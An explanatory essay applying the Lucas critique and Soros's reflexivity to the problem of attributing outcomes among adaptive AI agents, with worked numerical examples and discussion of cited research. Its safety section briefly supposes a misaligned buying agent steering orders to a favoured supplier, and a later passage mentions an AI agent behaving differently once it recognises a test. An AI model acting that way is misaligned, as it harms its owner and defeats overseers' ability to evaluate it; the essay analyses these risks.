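# The Lucas critique and reflexivity: can we say what an AI system causes when other agents adapt to it?

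## The two arguments and the question they raise about AI

The Lucas critique is an argument in economics that a relationship found in past data under one government policy may fail under another, because people make different decisions when the policy changes. Reflexivity is a related idea from philosophy and finance that beliefs about a market or a society change that market or society. Both ideas were first applied to people, but they also apply to AI agents when large numbers of them interact. AI agents are programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. The two ideas raise a practical question about these agents, which is whether anyone can say which system caused an outcome that a population of them produced.

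### A price rise with several possible causes

Suppose all the buyers and sellers in a wholesale market use AI agents, and one firm replaces its buying agent with a newer one. Over the following month, the average price the firm pays for a case of paper rises from 100 to 106, and the finance director asks whether the new agent caused the increase.

Researchers already study markets much like this. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) describes experiments in which one language model bargains as buyer and another as seller over the prices of real consumer products. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) cites early tests in which the choices of AI shopping agents depended strongly on the underlying model.

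The obvious method is to compare the month after the swap with the month before, which gives a rise of 6. If the cost of wood pulp also rose that month, the comparison is misleading, and the usual fix is to subtract the rise seen by buyers who kept their old agents. It is harder to correct for sellers adapting to the new agent. Suppose the selling agents learn within a week that the new buyer never walks away from a second offer, and raise their opening prices. The month's prices then reflect changes in both the buyer's and the sellers' behavior. If the sellers raise their opening prices for everybody, the other buyers also pay more because of the new agent, and subtracting their increase leaves out part of its effect.

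Suppose, finally, that pulp costs stayed flat and that someone could rerun the month with the new buyer in place but the selling agents behaving as they did before the swap. In the rerun, the firm pays 98. The new agent therefore bargains better than the old one against sellers who have not changed, but the firm pays more with it in the actual market. "The new agent raised the price by 6" and "the new agent lowered the price by 2, and the sellers' response raised it by 8" are both fair descriptions of the month.

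Those figures are invented, but Ning (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, found a similar reversal in a simulated subscription market. Two sellers each choose a monthly markup (0, 4 or 8) and one of three ways of wording their fees, and a language model picks one of the two offers or neither. Ning compared a buyer that has a calculator with one that receives the verified total cost of each offer. With equal weight on all 81 combinations of seller choices, the buyer with the calculator picked a best offer more often (84% of the time, against 68.57%). Ning then worked out which combinations the sellers would have reason to choose against each buyer, and looked at the worst of these for consumers. In those cases, consumer surplus (roughly, what the service is worth to the buyer minus what the buyer pays) was 32.92 for the buyer with the calculator and 53.06 for the buyer with the totals. This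 kind of reversal can happen because a buyer that makes few mistakes may still make them at the prices that are most profitable for sellers.

The study is good evidence that a ranking can flip once sellers respond, but it doesn't reliably show how often this happens. The sellers' responses are computed, and no seller in the study learns or adjusts anything. The gap between the two buyers is also unstable. When Ning resampled the scenarios and solved the sellers' problem again each time, it ranged from −13.32 to 33.77.

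A *regime* is the set of rules and conditions that agents face, including how a particular AI system or authority behaves towards them. When the firm replaced its buyer, the selling agents faced a new regime. A *strategy* is an agent's rule for turning what it observes into actions. (Machine-learning researchers call this a "policy", but here "policy" means what governments and deployers do.) *Adaptation* is a change of strategy in response to a change of regime. A selling agent that always cuts its price when the warehouse is full is not adapting when it does so, because it is following the same rule as before. It adapts if it drops that rule because the new buyer will pay the higher price anyway. An *attribution claim* is a statement that a particular AI system caused an outcome, or a share of it, and the finance director is asking for one.

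### Lucas and Soros

In his 1976 paper *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, the economist Robert Lucas criticised the large statistical models that economists then used to advise governments. These models relied on *reduced-form relationships*, which are statistical relationships that economists fitted to past data without modelling the decisions that produced the data. Lucas argued that people's strategies depend on the regime, so a new policy changes the relationships that the models treat as fixed. A forecaster therefore needs something *policy-invariant*, which means unchanged when the regime changes. The usual candidates are *deep parameters*, features such as preferences and technology from which economists derive strategies and which they assume to be policy-invariant. For a selling agent, the natural candidate is the goal its owner has set. Economists who work this way often also assume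 *rational expectations*, which means that agents' forecasts match the true probabilities of the system they are in.

The investor George Soros (2014), in *Fallibility, Reflexivity, and the Human Uncertainty Principle*, starts from nearly the opposite assumption. Soros argues that people never perfectly understand a situation they take part in, but they act on their view of it, and their actions change it. For example, investors who believe that markets are efficient will invest differently because of that belief, which changes the market, though not necessarily towards efficiency. *Reflexivity* is this loop, in which beliefs about a system change the system, and the changed system then changes the beliefs. He and Lucas both name the economist Frank Knight, writing in 1921, as a forerunner.

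The two arguments are easy to confuse. Lucas's requires a change of regime, in which someone alters a policy or replaces an agent and others respond, whereas a reflexive loop can start without one. In the paper market, the buying agents might read a forecast that paper will soon be scarce and stock up early, which makes paper scarce and confirms the forecast. On Lucas's account, the outside observer has used a relationship from the wrong regime and could in principle find a better one. On Soros's, the participants' beliefs are part of what the observer is trying to describe, and those beliefs may change when participants read the observer's findings. For example, if a trade journal reports that the new buying agent overpays, the selling agents have one more reason to charge it extra.

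### What makes an agent adaptive

Both arguments apply only to things that would behave differently if their circumstances changed, so we need to know which machines would. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that something is an agent if it would change its strategy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent by this test, because it would set a different price if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

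In their worked example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The ground is icy, so the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. Now suppose someone lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1. A mouse that learns of the change will head left and still get the cheese with probability 0.7, while one that doesn't will keep heading right and get it with probability 0.3.

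The two cases differ because of what the mouse knows. A *pre-policy intervention* is a change made before agents choose their strategies, so they can adapt to it, while a *post-policy intervention* comes after their strategies are fixed. The imaginary rerun of the paper market, with the sellers held to their old behaviour, was a post-policy intervention. In the real month, the selling agents found out about the new buyer and adjusted, which is much closer to a pre-policy intervention.

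On this definition, Lucas's argument applies to every agent. His premise is that strategies vary with the regime, and Kenton and colleagues define an agent by that kind of variation. But an agent may change its strategy only slightly, or only after a year, and in the meantime the old data may still be good enough.

The answer also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If someone converts a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat keeps working as before, so it is not an agent by itself. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the conversion. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). The system's strategy stops changing when training ends, so only the system together with its training process counts as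 an agent. A selling agent might therefore not adapt at all this week, even though the company that retrains it every month adapts a good deal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for modellers. Non-adaptive agents' actions and surroundings vary over time, but adaptive agents' strategies vary too, so a model of them has to include the learning process that drives those strategies.

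### Forecasting, predicting and attributing

People often confuse three tasks that need different evidence. One is forecasting under an unchanged regime, which in the paper market means predicting next month's price while every firm keeps the agent it has. A reduced-form relationship may do this very well. Lucas praised the forecasting record of the models he was attacking, and denied only that this record was evidence of how reliable they were for comparing policies.

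Before it swapped its buyer, the firm needed to predict the effect of a new regime, which is the task that concerned Lucas. The relevant strategies do not exist yet, so no record of past prices contains them. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) make much the same complaint about how AI is built, with the developer in the place of Lucas's government. Developers train and test a system on data from before deployment. People, organisations and other algorithms then adapt to the deployed system, and its performance in use departs from its performance in testing. They add that the harder a system exploits old patterns, the more reason it gives others to change them, and they call this kind of optimisation "self-undermining". The paper argues for a position and does not measure the effect. Its opening illustration is an imaginary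 case in which booking agents make so many phantom reservations that fully booked restaurants stand empty.

The finance director has to attribute a past outcome, which is in one respect easier than predicting a future one. The sellers have already adapted and the results are in the accounts, so nobody has to predict how they will treat the new buyer. She still has to estimate what would have happened that month if the firm had kept its old agent. The old regime would have continued, so the old data may be a decent guide. Soros holds that in human affairs people can explain the past with more certainty than they can predict the future. But besides whether the swap made a difference, the director may well want to know how much of the increase was due to the agent and how much to the sellers, or whether some other new agent would have done better. To answer at least the second of these questions,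 she needs to know how sellers would have treated a buyer they never met, so she faces the same problem as someone predicting a new regime.

### Why it matters for safety

The rise of 6 could have a worse cause than opportunistic sellers. The new buying agent may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what its owner wants, and may steer orders to a favoured supplier at a poor price. The accounts might look the same in either case. If nobody can separate what the agent did from how the market responded, harm from a misaligned system can be mistaken for ordinary market adjustment.

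Finance has already had a case where it was hard to assign causes. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost roughly a trillion dollars in fifteen minutes, while trading volume ran at almost eight times its level at the same time the day before. High-frequency trading algorithms were reacting to one another in a feedback loop. Later research, including a 2017 study cited by Hammond and colleagues, concluded that the algorithms did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market. That conclusion might mean that the crash would have happened without the algorithms but been smaller, or that the algorithms behaved normally in a market that something else had already disrupted.

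The law offers a partial solution to this difficulty. Hammond and colleagues point out that even when it is clear who is responsible for each agent, it may be unclear how to divide responsibility for a harm among several of them. They suggest that joint and several liability could help. Under that doctrine, an injured party can recover the whole loss from any one of those responsible. This compensates the victim but does not identify which system an operator should repair or switch off.

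*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower danger. As AI systems take over work and decisions, people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any one system seizing power. Each system might follow its instructions correctly while the systems' combined effect drifts away from what people want, and rapid growth could hide the change. This is an argument about incentives, and it describes a possibility that no one has measured. Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to watch for it, such as tracking AI's share of national output and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, but they admit that many of these systems have no outside standard to measure against. Even good figures would show a drift without identifying the systems behind it. A regulator who wanted to reverse the drift would have to choose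 which systems to restrict. That restriction would be a change of regime, and the remaining agents could adapt to it.

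## Lucas's case: past estimates fail when agents change strategy

A regulator who restricts some AI systems to reverse a trend is relying on a guess about what the remaining agents will do. Lucas was writing about governments in much the same position. In the early 1970s many economists believed, based on large statistical models, that a country could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps thought this had to be wrong, because people would eventually notice that all prices were rising together. Lucas agreed with them, and in his paper he explained why the models seemed to show otherwise.

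Lucas argues that the true relationships in an economy differ before and after a policy change. He sets aside the errors that come from having few or noisy data, which more data would reduce. Even an economist who knew the old relationships perfectly would get the effects of the new policy wrong. Fifty more years of data from the old regime would only make her more confident in numbers that don't apply to the new one.

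### Why the fixed numbers move

The models Lucas criticised share a common form:

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, e(t))

Here y(t) is the state of the economy in period t (output, prices, employment and so on), x(t) is the set of outside influences, including whatever the government controls, and e(t) is a set of random shocks. The economist chooses the form of the equations, F, and then estimates θ (theta), a list of fixed numbers such as the share of an extra pound of income that households spend. To evaluate a policy, she feeds in a planned path for x, runs the equations forward, and compares the result with that of another path.

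This works only if θ stays the same when x follows a new path. Lucas objects that F and θ come from the decision rules, or strategies, of households and firms, who choose these rules based partly on what they expect to happen. For example, how much a household spends out of a bonus depends on whether it expects another one. If the government changes how it sets taxes, households have reason to change both their expectations and their spending rules. An analyst who holds θ fixed while comparing policies therefore assumes that people will keep expecting the old policy after the new one starts.

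In Lucas's example of household spending, a household spends whatever it believes its long-run income to be. Because its income changes in both lasting and temporary ways, it estimates the long-run level from a weighted average of past years. An economist who observes the household for long enough will find an equation that predicts its spending well from its past income. If the government then announces a permanent supplement of 100 a year, the household knows the increase will last and raises its spending by the full 100 at once. The economist's equation, however, treats the supplement like any other fluctuation. If the household values next year's income at 95% of this year's, and gives each past year 0.7 times the weight of the year after it, the equation predicts extra spending of about 34 in the first year, 53 in the second and 67 in the third. The prediction eventually approaches 100,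 but Lucas shows that for other policies, such as a supplement that keeps growing, the error never goes away.

Ignoring expectations can also cause large errors. Lucas examines a study in which Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson treated each tax credit for firms that buy equipment as permanent. Governments often use these credits as a temporary stimulus, and a firm that expects a credit to disappear next year has a strong reason to buy now. Lucas calculates that if credits last a year on average and are then unavailable for five, introducing one raises the amount of equipment firms want by about 4.5 times as much as the permanent-credit method implies. In the most extreme case he considers, the ratio is about 7. These calculations come from a simple model in which firms adjust fully within a year, and he expects that more realistic delays would reduce the 4.5 somewhat.

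### Good forecasts from the wrong model

Lucas grants that the models forecast well, which is surprising if θ moves. He explains that forecasters didn't really use the theory in their textbooks. In practice they treated θ as something that drifts, and adjusted their equations to follow it. The theory implies that more data always help, yet forecasters ignored figures from before 1947. They also re-estimated their equations often, and when an equation had missed in the same direction for several quarters, they shifted it by the average miss.

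Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott had recently described a model of this kind, in which θ takes a small random step each period. Next quarter's forecast can be very good in such a model, because θ has had little time to move. But the steps add up without limit, so a simulation of the distant future is uninformative, however good the short-run record. Retraining a pricing or fraud-detection system every week on fresh data is similar, and the system's accuracy from week to week is weak evidence about what would happen after a change of regime.

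Lucas thinks a policymaker can't avoid the problem by looking only a few quarters ahead and hoping that θ moves slowly. Some policies shift θ at once. For example, if a government announces a one-year tax surcharge, households barely cut their spending, so the share of after-tax income they spend jumps immediately. Where θ does move slowly, the harm comes later but still matters. Lucas points out that the models roughly predicted the first phase of the inflation of his day but missed the later worsening of the trade-off between inflation and unemployment.

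### The Phillips curve

The Phillips curve is the observed tendency for inflation to be high when unemployment is low. *Lucas Critique* (Ljungqvist, 2018) calls it a classic example of the mistake, because economists treated a pattern in past data as a set of options from which governments could choose. Ljungqvist illustrates this with a small version of Lucas's model in which output replaces unemployment.

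Producers sell in many separate markets. Each sees the price in its own market but not the general price level. A high local price may mean that demand for the producer's goods has risen, which is a reason to produce more. It may also mean that all prices have risen, which is no reason at all. The producer has to guess how much of the surprise is local. Let σz² be the variance of local price movements and σm² the variance of unexpected movements in the general price level. The best guess is that a fraction Ω of any surprise is local, where

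Ω = σz² / (σm² + σz²)

If α measures how strongly producers respond to a rise they believe to be local, then output across the whole economy, measured from its normal level, is

output = αΩ × (inflation − expected inflation)

The local surprises cancel out across markets, leaving only the general surprise. Producers respond to it because they mistake part of it for good news about their own market.

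Suppose α and both variances are 1, so that Ω is 0.5, and inflation has averaged 2% for years, so everyone expects 2%. An economist who plots output against inflation finds a line with a slope of 0.5. If the government then raises inflation to 5%, output rises by 1.5 points in the first year, as the line predicts. But once producers expect 5%, there is no surprise, and output goes back to where it was. If the government instead keeps average inflation at 2% but becomes more erratic, so that σm² rises to 4, Ω falls to 0.2, because producers learn that most price surprises are general and respond less to all of them.

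| Regime, once producers understand it | Line the economist would fit | Output in a year of 5% inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Average inflation 2%, σm² = 1 | 0.5 × inflation − 1 | 1.5 above normal |
| Average inflation 5%, σm² = 1 | 0.5 × inflation − 2.5 | normal |
| Average inflation 2%, σm² = 4 | 0.2 × inflation − 0.4 | 0.6 above normal |

The slope and the intercept are both part of θ, and both depend on how the government behaves. The slope is the same in the second row, so an economist who checked only the slope would conclude that the relationship still held.

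A more sophisticated economist might look for a long-run trade-off by including past inflation in the equation, but Lucas shows that this can mislead too. Suppose that half of each year's inflation tends to carry over into the next, and producers know it. The fitted equation then has a coefficient of 0.5 on this year's inflation and −0.25 on last year's. Adding the two, as economists usually did, implies that each point of permanent inflation raises output by 0.25 points forever, when in the model it doesn't raise output at all. Economists had tested Friedman and Phelps's claim by running simulations of this kind on most of the major models, and the claim had failed every time, but if Lucas is right, those tests had no bearing on it.

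### Putting the regime into the model

Lucas's correction is to stop treating policy as an arbitrary list of future values for x. He describes it as a rule, x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t)), where λ (lambda) is a set of numbers that describe how the authority behaves and η is a random disturbance. The economy then follows

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), e(t))

A policy change is a change in λ. It affects the economy through x, as in the old models, and also by changing θ. In the Phillips-curve example, λ contains the average rate of inflation and its variance, while θ contains the slope and intercept. The economist now has to learn the function θ(λ), which describes the strategies people would use under each regime.

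This gives the strongest form of the case against using old data. If all the data come from one regime, they show θ(λ) at a single value of λ. Any number of functions pass through one point, and the data cannot tell them apart. To get further, the economist has to bring in something from outside, such as evidence from other regimes or a theory of how people choose. (Economists who took up Lucas's programme mostly chose theory, in the form of rational-expectations models.)

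Lucas thinks there is some hope of predicting a policy's effects when the authority changes its rules openly and people understand the change, because the economist and the public then have the same regime in mind. When a policy changes through a series of unexplained decisions, people find out slowly and respond unevenly, and he thinks no conceivable model could predict the effects. Governments that want to forecast how citizens will respond therefore have to "take the latter into their confidence". Developers often update a deployed AI system without telling the people and programs that deal with it, so these updates fall into the case that Lucas thought hopeless.

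Lucas claimed little originality and credited the founders of econometrics with most of these ideas. In the 1930s, Ragnar Frisch had used the word "autonomy" for relationships that survive changes elsewhere in the economy. In 1944, Trygve Haavelmo compared a non-autonomous relationship to a chart of a car's top speed against pressure on the throttle. The chart may be very accurate on a flat, dry road, but it doesn't explain how the car works, and it fails when the road or the engine changes. Jacob Marschak, whom Lucas cites, argued in 1953 that a decision-maker can do without knowing the underlying structure only while it stays the same. Lucas added a reason to expect relationships to fail when policy in particular changes, which is that they reflect choices people make with policy in mind.

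### Financial authorities that learn from old crises

The most direct application to AI concerns central banks and financial regulators. Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, imagine an authority that delegates part of its work to an AI system. They expect AI to be good at "micro" work, such as catching fraud and checking that each bank follows the rules. They doubt that it can do the "macro" work of preventing crises that threaten the whole financial system, and they put the Lucas critique first among their reasons. A system trained on historical data learns how banks responded to the rules of the time. If the authority then uses what the system has learned to control the banks, the banks may respond differently. Their response also depends on what they believe about the authority's intentions, which the data don't record.

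Data on crises are scarce. Daníelsson and colleagues cite a database in which a typical OECD country has a systemic crisis one year in 43, and after each one the authorities rewrite the rules. Modern methods for estimating causal effects from data help little, because they can show what a past intervention did but not what would happen in a regime nobody has tried. The three economists conclude that the system would need a structural model, one that represents how the authority's actions cause others to respond.

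Their comparison with board games shows when a machine can make up for the lack of data. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself, so it could generate as many games as it needed, including games with positions no human had ever reached. This worked because the rules were fixed and its opponent's objective was known. In finance, participants come and go, invent new products, and have objectives nobody is sure of, so simulated data about an untried regime are only as good as the assumptions about those objectives.

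In a follow-up, *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) say that this problem affects macro work but generally not micro work, where rules change slowly and a system can relearn them. That exemption looks too generous, because banks can also adapt to ordinary rules for individual banks. In a later policy brief, *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) describe how a bank could use AI to get around a borrowing limit by finding a form of borrowing that carries the same risk but that the rule treats differently. The problem seems to depend on whether firms respond faster than the supervisor can relearn, and AI could speed up both.

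The same brief describes reactions that remain hidden until a crisis. When prices fall sharply, each bank must decide whether to hold, buy, or sell before the others do. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI systems to hold after small shocks, which calms markets, and to sell together after large ones, which could shorten a crisis from days or weeks to minutes or hours. An authority that had seen only small shocks might well conclude that AI makes the system safer. This prediction is theoretical, as is the similar conclusion that *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) draws from a game-theoretic model.

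Two problems are mixed together here. A trading system that buys after a 2% fall and sells after a 20% fall may have had the same strategy all along. In that case, the authority's mistake is to extrapolate to a 20% fall, which it has never seen, and the Lucas critique doesn't apply because the system hasn't adapted. The critique would apply if the central bank set up a new emergency lending scheme. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that private AI systems will take the central bank's expected response into account when they decide whether to sell, so the scheme may change how large a fall makes them run.

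The difference matters for their proposed remedy, in which the authorities' AI systems directly question private ones about how they would react to a shock or a new policy. Questioning can reveal parts of an existing strategy that market conditions have never triggered. It is less helpful if the bank will retrain its system after the new scheme begins. A bank that knows its answers will influence regulation also has a reason to make them reassuring.

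### The same argument from machine learning

Trivedi and colleagues, who don't cite Lucas, reach a very similar conclusion from the standard description of a learning problem. A system in state s takes an action a, and a probability rule P(s′|s, a) gives the chance of each possible next state s′. The rule doesn't depend on the system's strategy, so historical data is a reliable guide to it. Neither is true once others adapt to the deployed system, and the rule becomes Pπ(s′|s, a), where π is the system's strategy.

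They call this *endogenous non-stationarity*. Deploying the strategy changes the dynamics the system faces, or the measure of its reward, because other agents respond. Changes that would have happened anyway, such as seasonal ones, don't count. The *train-test-deploy gap* is the system's performance under the historical dynamics minus its performance under the dynamics its deployment creates. In Lucas's terms, developers have measured θ under the old λ, and the new system is part of the new λ.

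An appendix to their paper sets out conditions under which more training makes a deployed system worse. Suppose the developers adjust the strategy slightly, in whichever direction most improves its score in training. Its performance in deployment then changes by

direct effect (others' strategies held fixed) + effect of others' responses

The paper market has this form, with a direct saving of 2 a case and a response that cost 8. Trivedi and colleagues assume that the other agents give their best response to the system, that these responses vary smoothly as the system changes, that the direct effect is positive, and that the responses hurt the system's performance. If the responses are also strong enough, the total effect is negative, so a change that improves performance in training worsens it in deployment.

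The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumptions. Few people would have doubted that harmful responses can outweigh a benefit if they are large, and the result gives no reason to expect them to be large in any particular market. Trivedi and colleagues also use the strength of the others' responses to measure how aggressively the system exploits old patterns. These are different, because a buyer can exploit a seller aggressively for a year without provoking a response if the seller has no way of noticing. Some responses also help the system. If a delivery company's scheduling agent becomes more punctual, warehouses may reorganise their shifts around it, and it will do better in use than it did in testing.

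They also address the obvious objection that a sufficiently capable system could predict how others will adapt and plan for it. They respond partly that such predictions concern situations that have never existed, so no past data describe them. This is Lucas's argument again, and it is their strongest point here. They add that there are too many participants to model in full, and that agents may react to the prediction itself. The system would also have to model its opponents' model of it, and so on without end. If it stops at some level, it is again treating somebody's behaviour as fixed.

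The endless regress is less of an obstacle than Trivedi and colleagues suggest. Game theorists usually avoid it by looking for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others, so they don't have to work through the levels one at a time. Trivedi and colleagues also point to financial markets, where decades of modelling haven't produced reliable long-range forecasts. But someone who can't forecast share prices may still be able to predict fairly well how traders will respond to a particular tax. Finally, they argue that open societies shouldn't let one system predict and steer everybody, even if it could. That may be right, but it doesn't affect whether the prediction is possible.

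### What the argument requires of the agents

Lucas's premises are about optimal decision rules, and Danielsson and Uthemann likewise describe AI as a rational maximising agent. Real AI agents often fall short of that. How much of the argument still holds if they respond to a new regime, but not optimally?

The negative conclusion still holds, because an old estimate goes wrong if strategies change, whether or not they change for the better. Trivedi and colleagues give an example, although they classify it as a best response. Research they cite found that habitual users of satellite navigation form weaker mental maps than people who find their own way. Nobody chooses to lose their sense of direction as a best response. But if, before satellite navigation became common, a company had measured how quickly drivers recover from a wrong instruction, its estimate would now be wrong. Similarly,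 in the formal argument in their appendix, the direct effect and the response effect are added in the same way whether the others optimise or follow some cruder rule. Optimisation matters only because it gives a reason to expect harm where interests conflict, since a seller's best response to a buyer's weakness is to exploit it.

Predicting the new value of θ requires knowing the rule by which agents adjust, which is much more than knowing that θ will change. In the earlier example, where the government raises inflation from 2% to 5%, the old line predicts 1.5 points of extra output, and Lucas's model predicts none once people have learned. If producers adjust only halfway and expect 3.5%, the surprise is 1.5 points and output rises by 0.75 points, so both predictions are off by 0.75 points. Assuming that agents optimise is attractive partly because it supplies an adjustment rule. For a selling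 agent that its owner retrains by trial and error, however, the actual rule may be to try a few prices and keep the first that does better than the old one.

The old estimate still works, though, when agents barely respond. If producers raise their expectation only from 2% to 2.1%, output rises by 1.45 points, close to the old prediction of 1.5. So data from before adaptation can help support conclusions about the regime after it, but Lucas shows that they can't do so by themselves. We also need evidence that strategies will change little, or will change in a known way, and a good forecasting record is evidence of neither. How much relationships shift in practice is an empirical question, both for economies and for AI agents.

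In one respect the problem is worse for AI agents than it was for Lucas. His economy has one government, which sets λ, and many households and firms, each too small to affect it. In a market full of AI agents, each agent's strategy is part of the regime that the others face. If the buyer changes its strategy, that changes λ for the sellers, and their responses then change λ for the buyer. One has to solve for all the strategies together, and there may be several solutions. Trivedi and colleagues stress that the same agents with the same incentives can often settle into different stable patterns, and that the timing or scale of a deployment may decide which. In that case θ isn't a function of λ. With the same costs, goals and new buyer, the paper sellers might settle at 100 or at 106, depending on which of them raised its price first and whether the others followed.

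## Soros's case: beliefs about a system change the system

The paper sellers who could settle at either 100 or 106 might end up at 106 only because each expected the others to charge it. George Soros built a theory of financial markets on expectations like these, which help bring about what they describe. He set it out in *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987) and has revised it several times since.

Soros argues that people thinking about a situation try both to understand it, which he calls the cognitive function, and to change it to their advantage, which he calls the manipulative function. Their beliefs can therefore change the situation they are about. Whether "it is raining" is true depends on the weather, but saying "I love you" can prompt a reaction that changes the speaker's feelings, and with them the truth of the statement. Soros wrote the cognitive function as y = f(x) and the manipulative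 function as x = φ(y), where x is the situation and y is the participants' view of it. Each function's input is the other's output, so he concludes that neither has an independent variable and that the facts no longer give an independent test of the beliefs.

Others had noticed parts of this. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote about self-fulfilling prophecies, and the philosopher Karl Popper, whose work inspired Soros, called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect". In *The Theory of Reflexivity*, a talk to a conference of economists, Soros (1994) argued that mistaken prices can change the *fundamentals*, the earnings and other facts that investors think prices reflect. He complained that people usually took him to be saying that psychology affects prices, which he agreed was trite.

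Soros's clearest cases are the booms in American conglomerates in the late 1960s and in property trusts in the early 1970s. Suppose a company earns 100 and has 100 shares, so it earns 1 per share. It sells 50 new shares and invests the money at a return of 10%. If the new shares sell for 10 each, the company earns an extra 50, and earnings per share stay at 1. If overexcited investors pay 20 each, the company earns an extra 100, and earnings per share rise to 1.33. Investors then see the growth they hoped for and mistakenly think it would have happened at any share price. Soros finds the same mistake in the bank lending to developing countries that ended in the crisis of 1982. Banks judged borrowers by measures such as debt relative to national output, and their own lending improved those measures.

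Soros thinks the feedback between beliefs and reality is often negative, which brings the two closer together. In a boom the feedback is positive, and a real trend and a misconception about it reinforce each other until the gap between belief and reality becomes too wide to ignore and the process reverses. In his 1994 talk, he admitted that his book had overstated the case. He said that many everyday events follow testable general laws, and that reflexivity matters because it occurs only intermittently.

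### An error that partly comes true

A simple model shows how an error can support itself. Suppose a firm's shares are correctly priced when the price P equals earnings e, with both measured on a scale where 100 is normal. A high share price makes capital cheap, which raises earnings:

e = 100 + b(P − 100)

Here b is the strength of the feedback. Investors overvalue the firm by 10 whatever it earns, so P = e + 10.

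If b is 0.5, investors first set the price at 110, which raises earnings to 105. They then pay 115, earnings rise to 107.5, and the steps shrink until the price settles at 120 and earnings at 110. An investor who claimed at the start that this was a firm with earnings of 110 was wrong at the time and would be right now. The error has partly made itself true, although the shares are still overpriced by 10. With b at 0.9, the same error takes the price to 200 and earnings to 190. As b approaches 1, the settling point moves up without limit, and at 1 every round adds another 10 and the price never settles. (A real firm would run out of profitable uses for the money, which is roughly where Soros's busts begin.)

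When b is 0.5, the extra 10 of earnings required both the investors' error and the feedback. If investors had priced the shares correctly, earnings would have been 100, so the error accounts for all 10. If cheap capital had made no difference to the firm, earnings would also have been 100, so the feedback accounts for all 10 as well. Both calculations are right, but they add up to 20 because they count the same increase twice. Dividing the 10 between the error and the feedback requires an additional rule for splitting their joint effect.

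An outsider who doesn't know the equations can't tell from a price of 120 and earnings of 110 that this is the reflexive firm just described. A firm that had improved, and earned 110 at any share price, would show the same figures if its shares were overpriced by 10. The two firms would differ if a baseless rumour raised the investors' error from 10 to 14. Earnings would then rise to 114 in the reflexive firm but stay at 110 in the improved one.

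The rumour supplies the independent variable that Soros says is missing, so circularity alone doesn't prove his case. When two things cause each other, an outsider can still measure both effects if something occasionally disturbs one of them from outside. To rule this out, Soros also needs the investors' rule, P = e + 10, to keep changing in ways nobody can predict. He believes such rules do change this way, arguing that people's misconceptions often involve what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where nobody knows the probabilities or even the full list of possibilities. That is a claim about how people err, and it doesn't follow from the two-way loop.

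### When the analyst's claim is an input

The investors' rule might change because somebody publishes a study of it. Suppose an analyst correctly reports that 10 of the firm's 110 in earnings come from overpriced shares. Investors read the report and stop overpaying, and price and earnings both fall to 100. Anyone who checks the report against the new data will find no overpricing and no extra earnings.

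Here Soros goes further than Lucas, whose economist studies a change of regime from outside. In this example, the only change is that the analyst has published an attribution claim. Lucas's argument would cover her report too if we counted it as part of the regime, since it is one of the conditions investors face, but she would then have to allow for its effect before she had finished writing it. (Thomas Sargent found a related puzzle in Lucas's own programme, since agents with rational expectations should already have foreseen the advice economists give governments.) Soros contrasts such cases with physics, where the discovery of the uncertainty principle did not change how particles behave.

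Something similar happens in real markets. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, cites research on "anomalies", patterns in past prices that would have let investors earn unusual returns. When academics publish an anomaly, institutions trade on it and the pattern weakens, though it doesn't always vanish.

Publication can't change the past, however. The analyst's claim about last year's earnings stays true no matter how investors react this year, and so does the finance director's claim about last month's paper price. But the reaction to either claim can make it an unreliable guide to the future. An AI agent that recognises a test causes a different problem, because its behaviour may change before there is any finding to publish.

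### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Economists had answered part of this long before Soros wrote. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) argued in *The Predictability of Social Events* that a forecaster can allow for people's reactions to a public prediction. They were replying to some social scientists of the early 1950s, who thought these reactions meant that public predictions about people could never be reliable.

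Suppose paper mills decide how much to produce from the price they expect, and the actual price is 180 minus half of the expected price. Without a forecast, the mills expect 100, so the price will be 130. If a forecaster publishes 130 and the mills believe her, they produce more and the price falls to 115. If she publishes 120 and they believe her, her forecast is correct.

In general, the price p is some function of the published forecast P, p = R(P), and the forecaster needs a value of P for which R(P) = P. Grunberg and Modigliani showed that such a value exists if R is continuous and bounded. With one price, the graph of R must meet the line p = P if the price has to lie between zero and some maximum and the graph has no jumps. For several variables, they used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result from topology.

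A correct forecast can exist without anyone being able to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster has to know every equation in the model, including how far people will believe her. If the mills give her forecast only half the weight and stick to 100 for the rest, the correct number to publish is 124 instead of 120. In Palacio-Vera's own model, a forecaster can be right without knowing how many people believe her if many people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, and people also learn from their mistakes. In a bank run, where everyone copies what they expect others to do, a forecast can come true because everyone believes it, even if nobody could have predicted the outcome privately.

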